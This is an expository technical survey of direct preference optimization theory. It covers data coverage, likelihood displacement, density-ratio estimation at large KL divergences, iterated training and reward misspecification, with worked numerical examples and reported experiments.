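Rafailov and colleagues also suggest a reason why a small $\beta$ could make the problem worse. One can treat the policy's score for each token as an estimate of the reward still to come. The value of an unfinished answer is then a soft maximum over all possible next tokens, including tokens that never follow it in the data. Suppose the reference policy gives 99% of its probability to next tokens with value 1, and 1% to an unseen token whose value the model wrongly estimates as 2. The unfinished answer then has a value of 1.02 at $\beta = 1$, 1.54 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.95 at $\beta = 0.01$. At a small $\beta$, one overestimated token can therefore determine the value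 of all the unfinished answers that lead to it.

### How much coverage DPO and RLHF need

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO requires better coverage than RLHF. They assume that the candidate answers come from the reference policy, that labels follow Bradley–Terry and that true rewards are bounded. Global coverage means that some constant $C$ satisfies

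$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

for every answer and every policy $\pi$ that training could produce. Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

They also assume that DPO learns well on its data, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ between implicit and true rewards on the reference policy's answers. Under global coverage, the trained policy then falls short of the best value of the RLHF objective by at most a constant multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The factor $C$ appears because $\varepsilon$ measures errors on the reference policy's answers, while performance depends on errors on the trained policy's answers, and the trained policy may give an answer up to $C$ times as often as the reference policy does.

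Without global coverage, there is no such guarantee. In the counterexample, the reference policy gives two of three possible answers a probability of 50% each and never produces the third. Both answers have a true reward of zero, so the reference policy is already optimal. Suppose another policy's implicit rewards for these two answers are both too low by a small amount $\delta$. Together the two answers keep a probability of $e^{-\delta/\beta}$, and the third gets the rest. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 gives the third answer 9.5%, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. In both cases, the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so the RLHF objective equals minus infinity. The shared error cancels in DPO's loss, so more comparisons of the first two answers would not correct it. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, even when the policy exactly minimizes IPO's expected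 loss.

Local coverage is enough for RLHF if the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$. The KL divergence of its optimal policy from the reference is then at most $2R/\beta$, so the data need to cover only policies within that distance. RLHF applies its KL penalty to answers sampled from the current policy, so the penalty takes effect as soon as the policy starts to produce unusual answers. DPO never samples from the policy during training, so it can't apply the penalty this way.

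The practical gap between the methods is smaller than the theorems suggest, since language models rarely rule out an answer completely. If the reference policy gave the third answer a probability of $10^{-20}$, the policy that gives it 9.5% would have a KL divergence of about 4 nats, which is a penalty of 0.4 in reward when $\beta = 0.1$. Global coverage would then hold, but only with an enormous constant $C$. If training could produce a policy that always gives one particular answer, and that could be any answer, $C$ would have to be at least the number of possible answers, and the guarantee for DPO would be useless.

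The guarantee for RLHF can also be weak. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the permitted divergence is 20 nats, and the optimal policy could make an answer nearly 500 million times as likely as the reference policy does. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would also apply to RLHF if the reward model's scores were unbounded, but they consider this unrealistic because developers commonly clip or normalize scores.

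Their own method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds to DPO's loss a KL penalty computed on unlabelled samples from the current policy. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, with three runs per setting and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
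| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's lower KL divergence is expected, since the method penalizes it directly. Its higher win rates are more interesting, but the table doesn't isolate the benefit of sampling, because a larger $\beta$ would also have kept DPO closer to the reference policy. HyPO's win rates were still below those of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

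Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their Theorem 4.1 states that a step of gradient descent on DPO's loss doesn't change the probability of an answer outside the support of the data. Their concern is that DPO has no signal to promote good answers that are missing from the data. In their experiments, raising the quality of the chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference.

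The proof treats each answer's log ratio as a free variable, which leaves out two things. One is that probabilities must sum to one. Suppose each answer has its own score, or logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A DPO step then raises the chosen answer's logit, lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount and leaves the unseen answer's unchanged. If the three probabilities start at 10%, 60% and 30%, moving each of the two logits by 1 changes them to 34%, 28% and 38%. The unseen answer's probability rises because the chosen answer gains only 24 of the 32 percentage points that the rejected answer loses.

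The proof also leaves out shared parameters, through which a training step on one answer changes the logits of others. In the model with separate logits, training on a single pair always raises the chosen answer's probability. The null-space argument therefore shows that bad solutions exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. To explain why the chosen answer's probability so often falls in real models, we need to look at how answers share parameters.

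### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where preference training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

They found both kinds in experiments with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then trained them with DPO on one prompt at a time. For each prompt they recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, and they averaged the results over ten prompts. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability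 went to variants such as lower-case "yes". When Gemma-2B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and "yes" and "Yeah" were among the tokens that gained most. The effect also appeared with IPO and in models without the initial fine-tuning.

A language model computes a hidden vector $h$ from the text so far and gives each token $z$ the logit $W_z \cdot h$, where $W_z$ is a vector that belongs to the token. To prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. Any other token's logit then changes in proportion to

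$$W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

If the two tokens have similar vectors, most of what they share cancels in the difference, and the remaining direction may have little to do with either token's meaning.

Suppose "No" has the vector (−1, 0), "Never" has (−1.5, 0.5) and "Yes" has (1, 0). The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (0.5, −0.5), which points toward "Yes". Moving $h$ in this direction lowers the logit of "No", lowers that of "Never" twice as fast, and raises that of "Yes".

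| Distance moved, in multiples of the difference | No | Never | Yes | Odds of No over Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 4.5% | 30.2% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 22.5% | 0.6% | 76.9% | 39.4 |

By the last row the model answers "Yes" most of the time, even though the odds of "No" over "Never", which DPO trains, have improved at every step. If the first row is the reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the fitted preference for "No" over "Never" is still only 55%, so training would continue in the same direction.

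For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the model's hidden vectors. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors at all token positions of the chosen answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A high CHES score predicts that the chosen answer's probability will fall in training. In one test, the pairs in UltraFeedback were ranked by this score, and models were trained on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The log-probabilities of the chosen answers fell more in subsets with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring subset. Edit distance, which had been suggested earlier as a measure of how similar two answers are, didn't predict the effect. In pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected answer was often longer than the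 chosen one, because a longer answer contributes more hidden vectors and their inner products are almost always positive.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a more general condition. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, and let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the weights that the loss puts on them. When a small training step uses only this pair, the chosen answer's log-probability changes at the rate

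$$d_w \lVert s_w\rVert^2 - d_l\, s_w\cdot s_l$$

DPO weights the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers, $s_w$ and $s_l$, equally, so the chosen answer's probability falls whenever $s_w \cdot s_l$ exceeds $\lVert s_w\rVert^2$. This condition has the same form as a positive CHES score. It holds, for example, when the gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the rejected answer's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the chosen answer's.

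Losses that score one answer at a time give the chosen and rejected answers separate weights. In the logistic version of direct imitation learning, both weights start at 0.5. When the log ratios reach −0.5 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, the weights are 0.62 and 0.05, so the rejected answer has nearly stopped influencing the update. This version tended to preserve the chosen answer's probability, sometimes after an early fall. BPO's loss depends on the same difference of log ratios as DPO's, so its two weights must be equal, although Chen, Wu and colleagues also place it among the methods with separate control.

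Displacement matters because shared parameters also lower the probability of answers similar to the two labelled ones, including whole categories such as refusals. The fall in the two labelled answers has little effect by itself. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so losing it entirely would not noticeably change the model's output.

Razin and colleagues demonstrated this by training two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself and labelled refusals as better than compliance. When both answers were the same type, a reward model chose between them. The models were already fairly safe, so for over 70% of requests both answers were refusals, and comparing two refusals gives no information about whether refusing is better than complying. DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's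 refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on held-out requests.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term that rewards the chosen answer's probability kept refusal rates from falling but raised them less than the filtering did. Training only on pairs in which both answers complied reduced refusals about as much as training on the full dataset. These experiments used small models and trained them only to refuse, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large mixed dataset. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for direct methods.

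### Restoring the missing constraint

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls the problem likelihood underdetermination and traces it to a part of DPO's loss that needs no labels. If people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$, and $\Delta$ is the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$, the expected loss for the pair splits into two parts:

$$-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\Delta \;+\; \tfrac12\big[\log(1+e^{\Delta})+\log(1+e^{-\Delta})\big]$$

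The optimizer, on the left, favours a gap in the direction of the preference. The regularizer, on the right, is smallest when the gap is zero, whichever answer people prefer. A developer can therefore apply it to any two answers, including unlabelled ones. Standard DPO applies it only to the labelled pairs.

Suppose the data contain one label, which prefers A to B, and C is unseen. DPO would drive the gap in implicit reward between A and B to infinity and place no constraint on C. Applying the regularizer with equal weight to all three pairs makes the optimal gap finite and determines C's probability. At the optimum, A's implicit reward is about 0.76 above C's, and B's is about 0.76 below C's. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the policy gives A 59%, B 13% and C 28%.

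In the general result, all unseen and tied answers have the same ratio to the reference policy, and the ratios of the labelled answers lie above or below that baseline. The result holds only if an optimum exists and the distribution that supplies the pairs gives every answer some probability. Giving unseen answers the same ratio amounts to assuming that they are all about average, which is cautious but may be false.

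The full regularizer covers every possible answer, so computing it is infeasible. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) approximates it by grouping unlabelled answers into a single "hyper-response" with their combined probability. For long answers, that probability is almost exactly one before and after training, so the hyper-response has an implicit reward of about zero. The approximation therefore anchors the labelled answers' implicit rewards near zero, but probability can still move between unlabelled answers within the group.

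*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes displacement to missing normalization. Its remedy is a term that discourages changes in the total probability of the two answers in a pair, so that probability lost by the rejected answer goes to the chosen one. Other methods limit large ratios directly, for example with a chi-squared penalty.

### When a falling likelihood is harmless

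Some fall in the chosen answers' probability is to be expected. Before DPO, developers often fine-tune the model on the chosen answers, and the result becomes the reference policy. If the reference policy then matches the distribution of chosen answers, their average log ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

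This is zero before training and negative after any change to the policy, good or bad. Rafailov and colleagues take this argument from earlier work and add their own test. In their summarization experiments, win rates first rose as the chosen answers became less likely, and declined only after a certain point. They conclude that falling likelihoods needn't be a problem and may even be necessary for improvement.

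Song and colleagues object that the reference policy is more likely to resemble the source of both candidates than the distribution of winners. In that case only the average over chosen and rejected answers has to fall, and the chosen answers could rise. But they also argue that a fall can be right because the best answer may not be in the data.

Suppose three answers have the feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and their rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, a linear function of the features. (The published example has the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the third answer the worst.) The data compare only the first two. Given the overall level of reward, a linear model can learn both weights from the difference between those two rewards, and it will correctly predict that the third answer is best. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives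 the third answer a probability of 98.9%. The second answer's probability falls from 33% to 1.1%, even though it wins nearly every comparison in the data.

A simulation with 100 answers and 16 features gave the same pattern. The best answer was missing from the data, and both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised its probability while lowering the probabilities of the preferred answers. In another simulation, with 500 answers that shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of the answers outside the data, although the data contained no evidence about their quality. Displacement is therefore useful because of generalization, which helps only if the features that distinguish the compared answers also predict the quality of the unseen ones.

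Benchmark results are mixed on how much displacement harms ordinary training. Chen, Wu and colleagues devised a correction called reward calibration, which rescales the gradients for the chosen and rejected answers so that training tends to lower the probability of the rejected answer without lowering that of the chosen one. On Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. The uncorrected model had scored about as well as random guessing on two of the multiple-choice tests, so the correction had fixed a failed run. On Qwen2.5-7B, where uncorrected DPO trained normally, the average rose only from 44.8 to 45.3. Razin and colleagues take DPO's general success at instruction following as a sign that displacement is often benign there.

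## Distant distributions, long responses and the number of samples needed

An answer can lie within the reference policy's support and still be so rare that no realistic dataset contains it. Statisticians have shown that, in several settings, the number of samples needed to learn about one distribution from another grows exponentially with the KL divergence between them. These results apply only partly to DPO, because two answers can be easy to compare even when the policy trained on that comparison is far from the data. If the results applied fully, DPO would hardly work, since preference-trained policies often end up tens of nats from their reference.

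### Exponential sample sizes

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution, the target, from samples of another. For example, one could estimate the average length of a trained policy's answers by sampling answers from the reference policy and weighting each by its density ratio. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that an accurate estimate takes about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the distribution sampled. This number is necessary and sufficient if the log density ratio stays close to its average across samples from the target. It is about 22,000 at 10 nats and 490 million at 20.

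Suppose an answer consists of 200 independent yes-or-no choices. The reference policy picks "yes" half the time, and the trained policy picks it 72% of the time. Each choice then contributes 0.1 nats to the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference, for a total of 20 nats. The trained policy's answers typically contain 144 yeses, but the highest count among a million answers from the reference policy will be around 134, so the sample will include no answers typical of the trained policy. The weights have a true average of 1, but their average in the sample will usually be less than 0.2. They may still look stable because the answers with enormous weights are missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the sample variance to check whether an estimate has converged.

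The exponent is approximate. In this example the log ratio has a standard deviation of 6 nats, so by the theorem the required number is somewhere between about a million and 200 billion. A large space does not necessarily require many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed this for one method of sampling paths across an $n \times n$ grid. The number of paths grows exponentially, but the two distributions are close, so a number of samples proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ is enough.

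McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a related limit on measuring the divergence itself. Suppose we know $p$ exactly but have only $N$ samples from $q$. Any method that gives a high-confidence lower bound on $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ for all distributions will almost never report more than $\ln N$. To see why, replace a fraction $1/N$ of $q$ with $p$. The divergence of $p$ from this mixture is at most $\ln N$, but $N$ samples from the mixture have at least a one in four chance of including none from the replaced part, in which case they look just like samples from $q$. With 60,000 samples, the limit is 11 nats.

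We can still measure how far a trained policy has moved, because both policies are language models whose probabilities we can compute. We sample answers from the trained policy and average the log ratio. The limit applies when the distribution in the denominator is known only through samples. McAllester and Stratos recommend using estimators without a guarantee when divergences are large, and found that these can work well.

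### The density chasm

Classifiers also estimate the ratio poorly at similar distances. When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate their samples almost perfectly even if its estimate of the ratio is poor. Rhodes and colleagues call this the density-chasm problem. They demonstrated it on two Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations of one and one millionth. The classifier had a single parameter, could represent the true ratio exactly, and was fitted by grid search, so only sampling error could make the estimate wrong. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far off. The divergence in this example is 13.3 nats, and exp(13.3) is about 600,000.

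In a second test, Rhodes and colleagues used pairs of correlated variables, with each pair adding about half a nat. Estimates from a single classifier became severely inaccurate above roughly 20 nats, or 40 pairs. This threshold was observed with particular models and sample sizes, and there is no reason to expect a sharp change at exactly 20. They also found that increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

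More data may not be enough, because the loss surface also becomes flat. In *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) studied two unit-variance Gaussians with centres $R$ apart, assuming unlimited data. The KL divergence between them is $R^2/2$. The logistic loss starts at 0.69 and has a minimum of about $\exp(-R^2/8)$, which is 0.007 when the KL divergence is 20 nats and $2 \times 10^{-9}$ when it is 80. Near the minimum, the gradient and the curvature shrink by the same exponential factor. Newton's method and gradient descent with ordinary step sizes therefore both need exponentially many steps to get close to the right answer.

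Dividing each gradient by its own length fixes this for the Gaussians, since the gradient's direction is still informative when its size is not. For a broader class of distributions, Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that the number of steps grows only polynomially if one also replaces the logistic loss with an exponential one, which has the same form as the $\sqrt{R_\theta}$ member of the Bregman family. Optimizers commonly used to train language models, such as Adam, also rescale gradients by their recent size, so flatness may be less of a problem with them than with plain gradient descent.

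### How text gets so far away

The log ratio of an answer is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. An average of 0.1 nats per token, which makes each token about 10% more likely, adds up to 20 nats over 200 tokens and 100 nats over 1,000. A change that would be hard to notice in any one word can therefore put whole answers beyond the range where Rhodes and colleagues' classifiers worked. Song and colleagues' DPO policies were 45 and 69 nats from their reference. Importance sampling at 45 nats would take about $3\times10^{19}$ samples.

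Large ratios can sometimes be estimated well. In *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) proved that least-squares and logistic estimators reach nearly the best possible rate even when the ratio has no upper bound, provided that very large values are rare enough. One of their examples has the unbounded ratio $x$ but a divergence of only 0.42 nats. Their condition is roughly that the ratio's tail under the denominator's distribution falls off at least exponentially. Text probably doesn't meet this condition in any useful way. The log-ratio is a sum of many token-level terms, so it tends to be roughly normal. That makes the ratio roughly log-normal, with a tail heavier than exponential.

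### Whether DPO's classifier faces a chasm

DPO's classifier only has to distinguish the two possible orderings of a pair of responses, not samples of the optimal policy from samples of the reference policy. The following is an inference from DPO's formulas, not a published theorem.

For a pair with true reward gap $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the two labelled orders is

$$\Delta\,\big(2\sigma(\Delta)-1\big)$$

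The policy's log-ratio gap for the same pair is $\Delta/\beta$.

| Share who prefer A to B | Reward gap | Divergence the classifier faces | Policy's log-ratio gap, β = 0.1 | Policy's log-ratio gap, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.08 nats | 4.1 nats | 41 nats |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.55 nats | 11 nats | 110 nats |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.8 nats | 22 nats | 220 nats |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.5 nats | 46 nats | 460 nats |

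The classifier's task stays well within the range where ratio estimation works. For the divergence to reach 20 nats, only one label in 490 million could go against the majority. Answer length makes no difference. If people split 75 to 25 over two answers of 2,000 tokens, the divergence is still 0.55 nats.

A smaller $\beta$ raises the number of labels needed, but much more slowly than the exponential results would suggest. Suppose people split 75 to 25 on a pair (or on a feature that many pairs share), and we want to estimate the policy's log-ratio gap with a standard error of 0.1 nats. This takes about 530 labels at $\beta = 1$, 53,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 5.3 million at $\beta = 0.01$, growing as $1/\beta^2$. If the number grew as the exponential of the log-ratio gap instead, it would rise from about 59,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ to $5\times10^{47}$ at $\beta = 0.01$.

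Noisy labels don't help with rare answers, though. If the pairs come from the reference policy and the best answers have a probability of one in a billion, nobody will label them, however easy they are to judge. Kim, Yun and colleagues proved a lower bound for this case in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026). It applies to every method whose pairs all come from the starting policy. In their worst case, the starting policy makes one answer $e^R$ times as likely as each of the others, while the target gives all answers similar probabilities. Each answer has its own parameter, so labels on one reveal little about another. The error in the estimated policy, measured by KL divergence, then can't fall faster than about $e^R/n$ with $n$ pairs. Here $e^R$ is again about 22,000 at $R = 10$ and 490 million at $R = 20$.

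When answers share features, the factor $e^R$ can be far smaller. Kim, Yun and colleagues define coverage by how much the features vary under the starting policy compared with the target, and this measure may grow only polynomially with $R$. In the example with 200 choices, a model with one parameter for the frequency of "yes" could learn from ordinary answers that people like yeses, then extrapolate to answers with 144 of them. It would need few labels, but the extrapolation would be right only if people's liking for yeses continued at the same rate. The exponential factor therefore applies to whatever the model can't infer from answers it has seen.

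### Chosen and rejected answers from different models

The argument from noisy labels assumes that people (or a judge) compared the two answers on their merits. Some datasets skip this step. They take every chosen answer from a strong model and every rejected answer from a weaker one, so the label records which model wrote the answer. If $p$ and $q$ are the two models' distributions and the answers are independent, the classifier faces a divergence of

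$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The sum of the KL divergences in both directions grows with response length. If two models differ by 0.1 nats per token in each direction, the sum is 40 nats over 200 tokens. The average reward gap at DPO's optimum is then also 40, compared with the 1 or 2 that ordinary disagreement produces, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy's log-ratio gap is 400 nats. The original density chasm problem applies to DPO here, because any consistent habit of style will separate chosen from rejected responses, and the labels contain almost no errors that could keep the estimate finite.

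Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such data in *More is Less*. They gave six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same supervised training, then applied DPO for three epochs using 10,000 safety prompts and answers from various sources. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the model itself wrote the rejected ones, a linear classifier separated the two groups with almost no overlap, and DPO's loss fell nearly to zero in the first few steps. When the model itself wrote both answers and a reward model ranked them, the groups overlapped and the loss fell slowly.

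Safety results were better with the overlapping data. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests for which a GPT-4o judge gave the answer the highest harm rating.

| Model | GPT-4o chosen, own answer rejected | Best and worst from 11 models | Best and worst of own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 39% | 29% |

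Wang and colleagues call the outcome in the first column reward hacking, because the model satisfied the training objective without becoming safe. However, the comparison changes more than the source of the answers, because a reward model judged which answer was safer in the last two columns and nobody did in the first. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the source better, and the differences between them are smaller. For Mistral, the difference is well within sampling error.

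It is also unclear which features the models relied on. Matching the average length of chosen and rejected answers lowered the attack success rate only from 51% to 49%, and removing formatting artefacts raised it to 60%. Across all the datasets, the safest models were trained on data with moderate separability, which is plausible if very similar answers carry little information about safety. The source of the answers made almost no difference on general benchmarks such as MMLU, so a large gap between chosen and rejected answers need not harm all of a model's abilities.

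Methods that contrast a set of preferred answers with a set of non-preferred ones, such as Higuchi and Suzuki's DDRO, depend in the same way on where the answers came from. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) starts from the same kind of data. If one model wrote all the answers and people approved half of them, the ratio of preferred to non-preferred density at any answer is the odds that it was approved. If every answer's chance of approval is between 1% and 99%, that ratio can't exceed 99, and the divergence stays below 4.6 nats at any length. If people wrote the good answers and a model wrote the bad ones, differences in style add up over tokens, and these methods have to estimate a ratio between distributions that grow further apart as answers get longer.

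### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues proposed crossing a chasm in several short steps. Their method, telescoping density-ratio estimation, places intermediate distributions $p_1, \dots, p_{m-1}$ between the two ends and uses the identity

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}$$

1. Take random pairs of samples, one from each end, and mix them in gradually changing proportions. For continuous data, the mixture is a weighted sum. For discrete data, it takes some components from one sample and the rest from the other.
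2. Train a classifier on each pair of neighbouring distributions. The classifiers share most of their parameters.
3. Multiply the estimated ratios, or add their logarithms.

Each step's ratio is much easier to estimate than the full ratio. Two unit Gaussians with a divergence of 20 nats have centres 6.3 units apart. Placing three equally spaced Gaussians between them creates four steps of 1.25 nats each. The four log ratios add up to the full log ratio at every point, but the divergences add up to only 5 nats, because divergence grows with the square of the distance.

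On the two Gaussians with very different widths, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. It also stayed accurate up to 80 nats in the test with correlated variables. Choi and colleagues' invertible network, an alternative, can't reduce the KL divergence between the distributions, because an invertible map leaves it unchanged. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) made this objection in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* and found that the method worked poorly on their problems.

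Srivastava and colleagues, who include Rhodes and Gutmann, also found a weakness in telescoping. Each classifier trains on two neighbouring distributions, but all of them must be accurate at the same point for the product of their ratios to be correct there. With two narrow Gaussians and three intermediate distributions, every classifier was accurate on its own training data but inaccurate on samples from the two ends, so the product was wrong. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed the mismatch but saw no harm from it in their experiments. Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to distinguish all the distributions at once, with intermediate distributions that overlap both ends.

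### Iterated training as a form of telescoping

Preference training can also be done in rounds. In online or iterated DPO, the current policy generates new pairs of answers, people or an AI judge label them, and another round of training follows. Between rounds, a developer can update the policy that generates the answers, the reference policy in the loss, or both.

Statistics has a precedent for updating both. In noise-contrastive estimation, the fitted model from one round can serve as the noise distribution in the next. Gutmann and colleagues report that this improved accuracy in simulations. The classifier is back at chance at the start of each round, because the noise already has every property the model has captured, and training concentrates on the properties the model has missed.

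Kim, Yun and colleagues analyse a version of online DPO that updates only the source of the answers and keeps the reference at the starting policy. Each round therefore estimates the whole ratio again, not one factor of a telescoping product. The gain comes from coverage. The first batch moves the policy somewhat closer to the target, so the next batch contains more relevant answers and gives a better estimate. If $C$ is the coverage factor, offline training needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reduce the parameter error to $\varepsilon$, while online training needs about the larger of $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$. With $C$ equal to a million, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is 10 billion pairs offline and about 7 million online.

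The theorem assumes that the model is linear and can represent the target, and that the labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly. In the paper's experiments on language models, online DPO outperformed offline DPO and kept improving from round to round, while some existing iterative methods got worse with more rounds. Training repeatedly on one AI judge's labels also risks overfitting to that judge.

Updating the reference as well looks more like telescoping, because the log ratios of successive policies add up to the log ratio of the last policy to the first. But the target moves too. Each round multiplies the current policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so $K$ perfect rounds give

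$$\pi_K \propto \pi_0\,\exp(K r/\beta)$$

In the earlier example, where people prefer A to B 75% of the time, ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ with a new reference each round give odds of 59,049 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. A single round at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the same 59,049 to 1. With more rounds, the policy collapses onto the single answer with the highest reward. Kim, Yun and colleagues raise this objection to REBEL, which fits differences in reward relative to the previous round's policy. They advise against resetting the reference in online DPO for the same reason. The policy no longer reflects how strongly people prefer each answer, though a developer who only wants the highest reward may not mind.

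Multiplying $\beta$ by the planned number of rounds would restore the original target. Kim, Yun and colleagues propose another correction for training on a reward model's scores, which is to subtract the implicit reward the policy has already learned. If the scores imply a gap of 1.1 and earlier rounds have produced 0.8, the next round has to fit only 0.3. This scheme is the closest of these to telescoping and to the updated noise distribution, since each round estimates only the remaining part of a fixed ratio. It needs numerical scores, because the learned reward can't be subtracted from a person's choice between two answers.

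Even then the resemblance is partial. Telescoping starts with samples from both ends and builds the intermediate distributions between them, whereas nobody has samples from the optimal policy. The first round has to find the right direction from the starting policy's own answers, and the theorem for online DPO still requires a first batch of at least about $C$ pairs, which in the worst case is exponential in $R$. Kim, Yun and colleagues show that a developer can avoid needing such a large first batch by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution designed to spread evenly over the model's features, and that two rounds are then enough. The design requires a known list of features and the ability to produce answers with any combination of them, which is much easier in a linear model than in a language model.

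## What is learned when the model cannot represent the true reward

Even with unlimited data that cover every outcome, a misspecified model can't reach the true density ratio. A logistic fit still converges, but to the closest ratio the model can express, with closeness averaged over the comparisons in the data. Two datasets with equally accurate labels can therefore produce different policies just because one compares certain answers more often.

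### DPO as a projection

Suppose people prefer one answer to another 75% of the time and the fitted model predicts 60%. The average logistic loss on that pair is 0.612. Training can reduce only 0.050 of this, which is the KL divergence between the true preference and the fitted one. The remaining 0.562 is the entropy of the labels, which is the same for every model.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, apply this to DPO. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $n_{ij}$ the number of comparisons between answers $i$ and $j$, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of implicit rewards that some setting of the policy's parameters can produce. With unlimited labels, DPO's implicit reward is

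$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(r^*_i-r^*_j)\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)$$

where each KL divergence is between two yes-or-no distributions. Gopalan and colleagues call this a weighted KL projection of the true reward onto $\mathcal{R}$. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, every term can be zero at once and the counts don't matter, provided that the comparisons connect all the answers. If it doesn't, reducing one term increases another, and the counts decide which pairs the model fits well.

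DPO's derivation avoids this problem by assuming that the policy can represent any distribution over answers for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou et al., 2026) describes such an assumption as standard in the theory and necessary for deriving the loss. Real language models have billions of parameters but vastly more possible answers, so most conceivable reward functions lie outside $\mathcal{R}$. Human preferences could still lie in or near $\mathcal{R}$, because they have a good deal of structure that a language model may be able to express.

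### Three answers and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues use a prompt with three answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, to show what can go wrong. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first answer's probability always lowers the second's, although both are better than the third. The policy starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three answers are equally likely.

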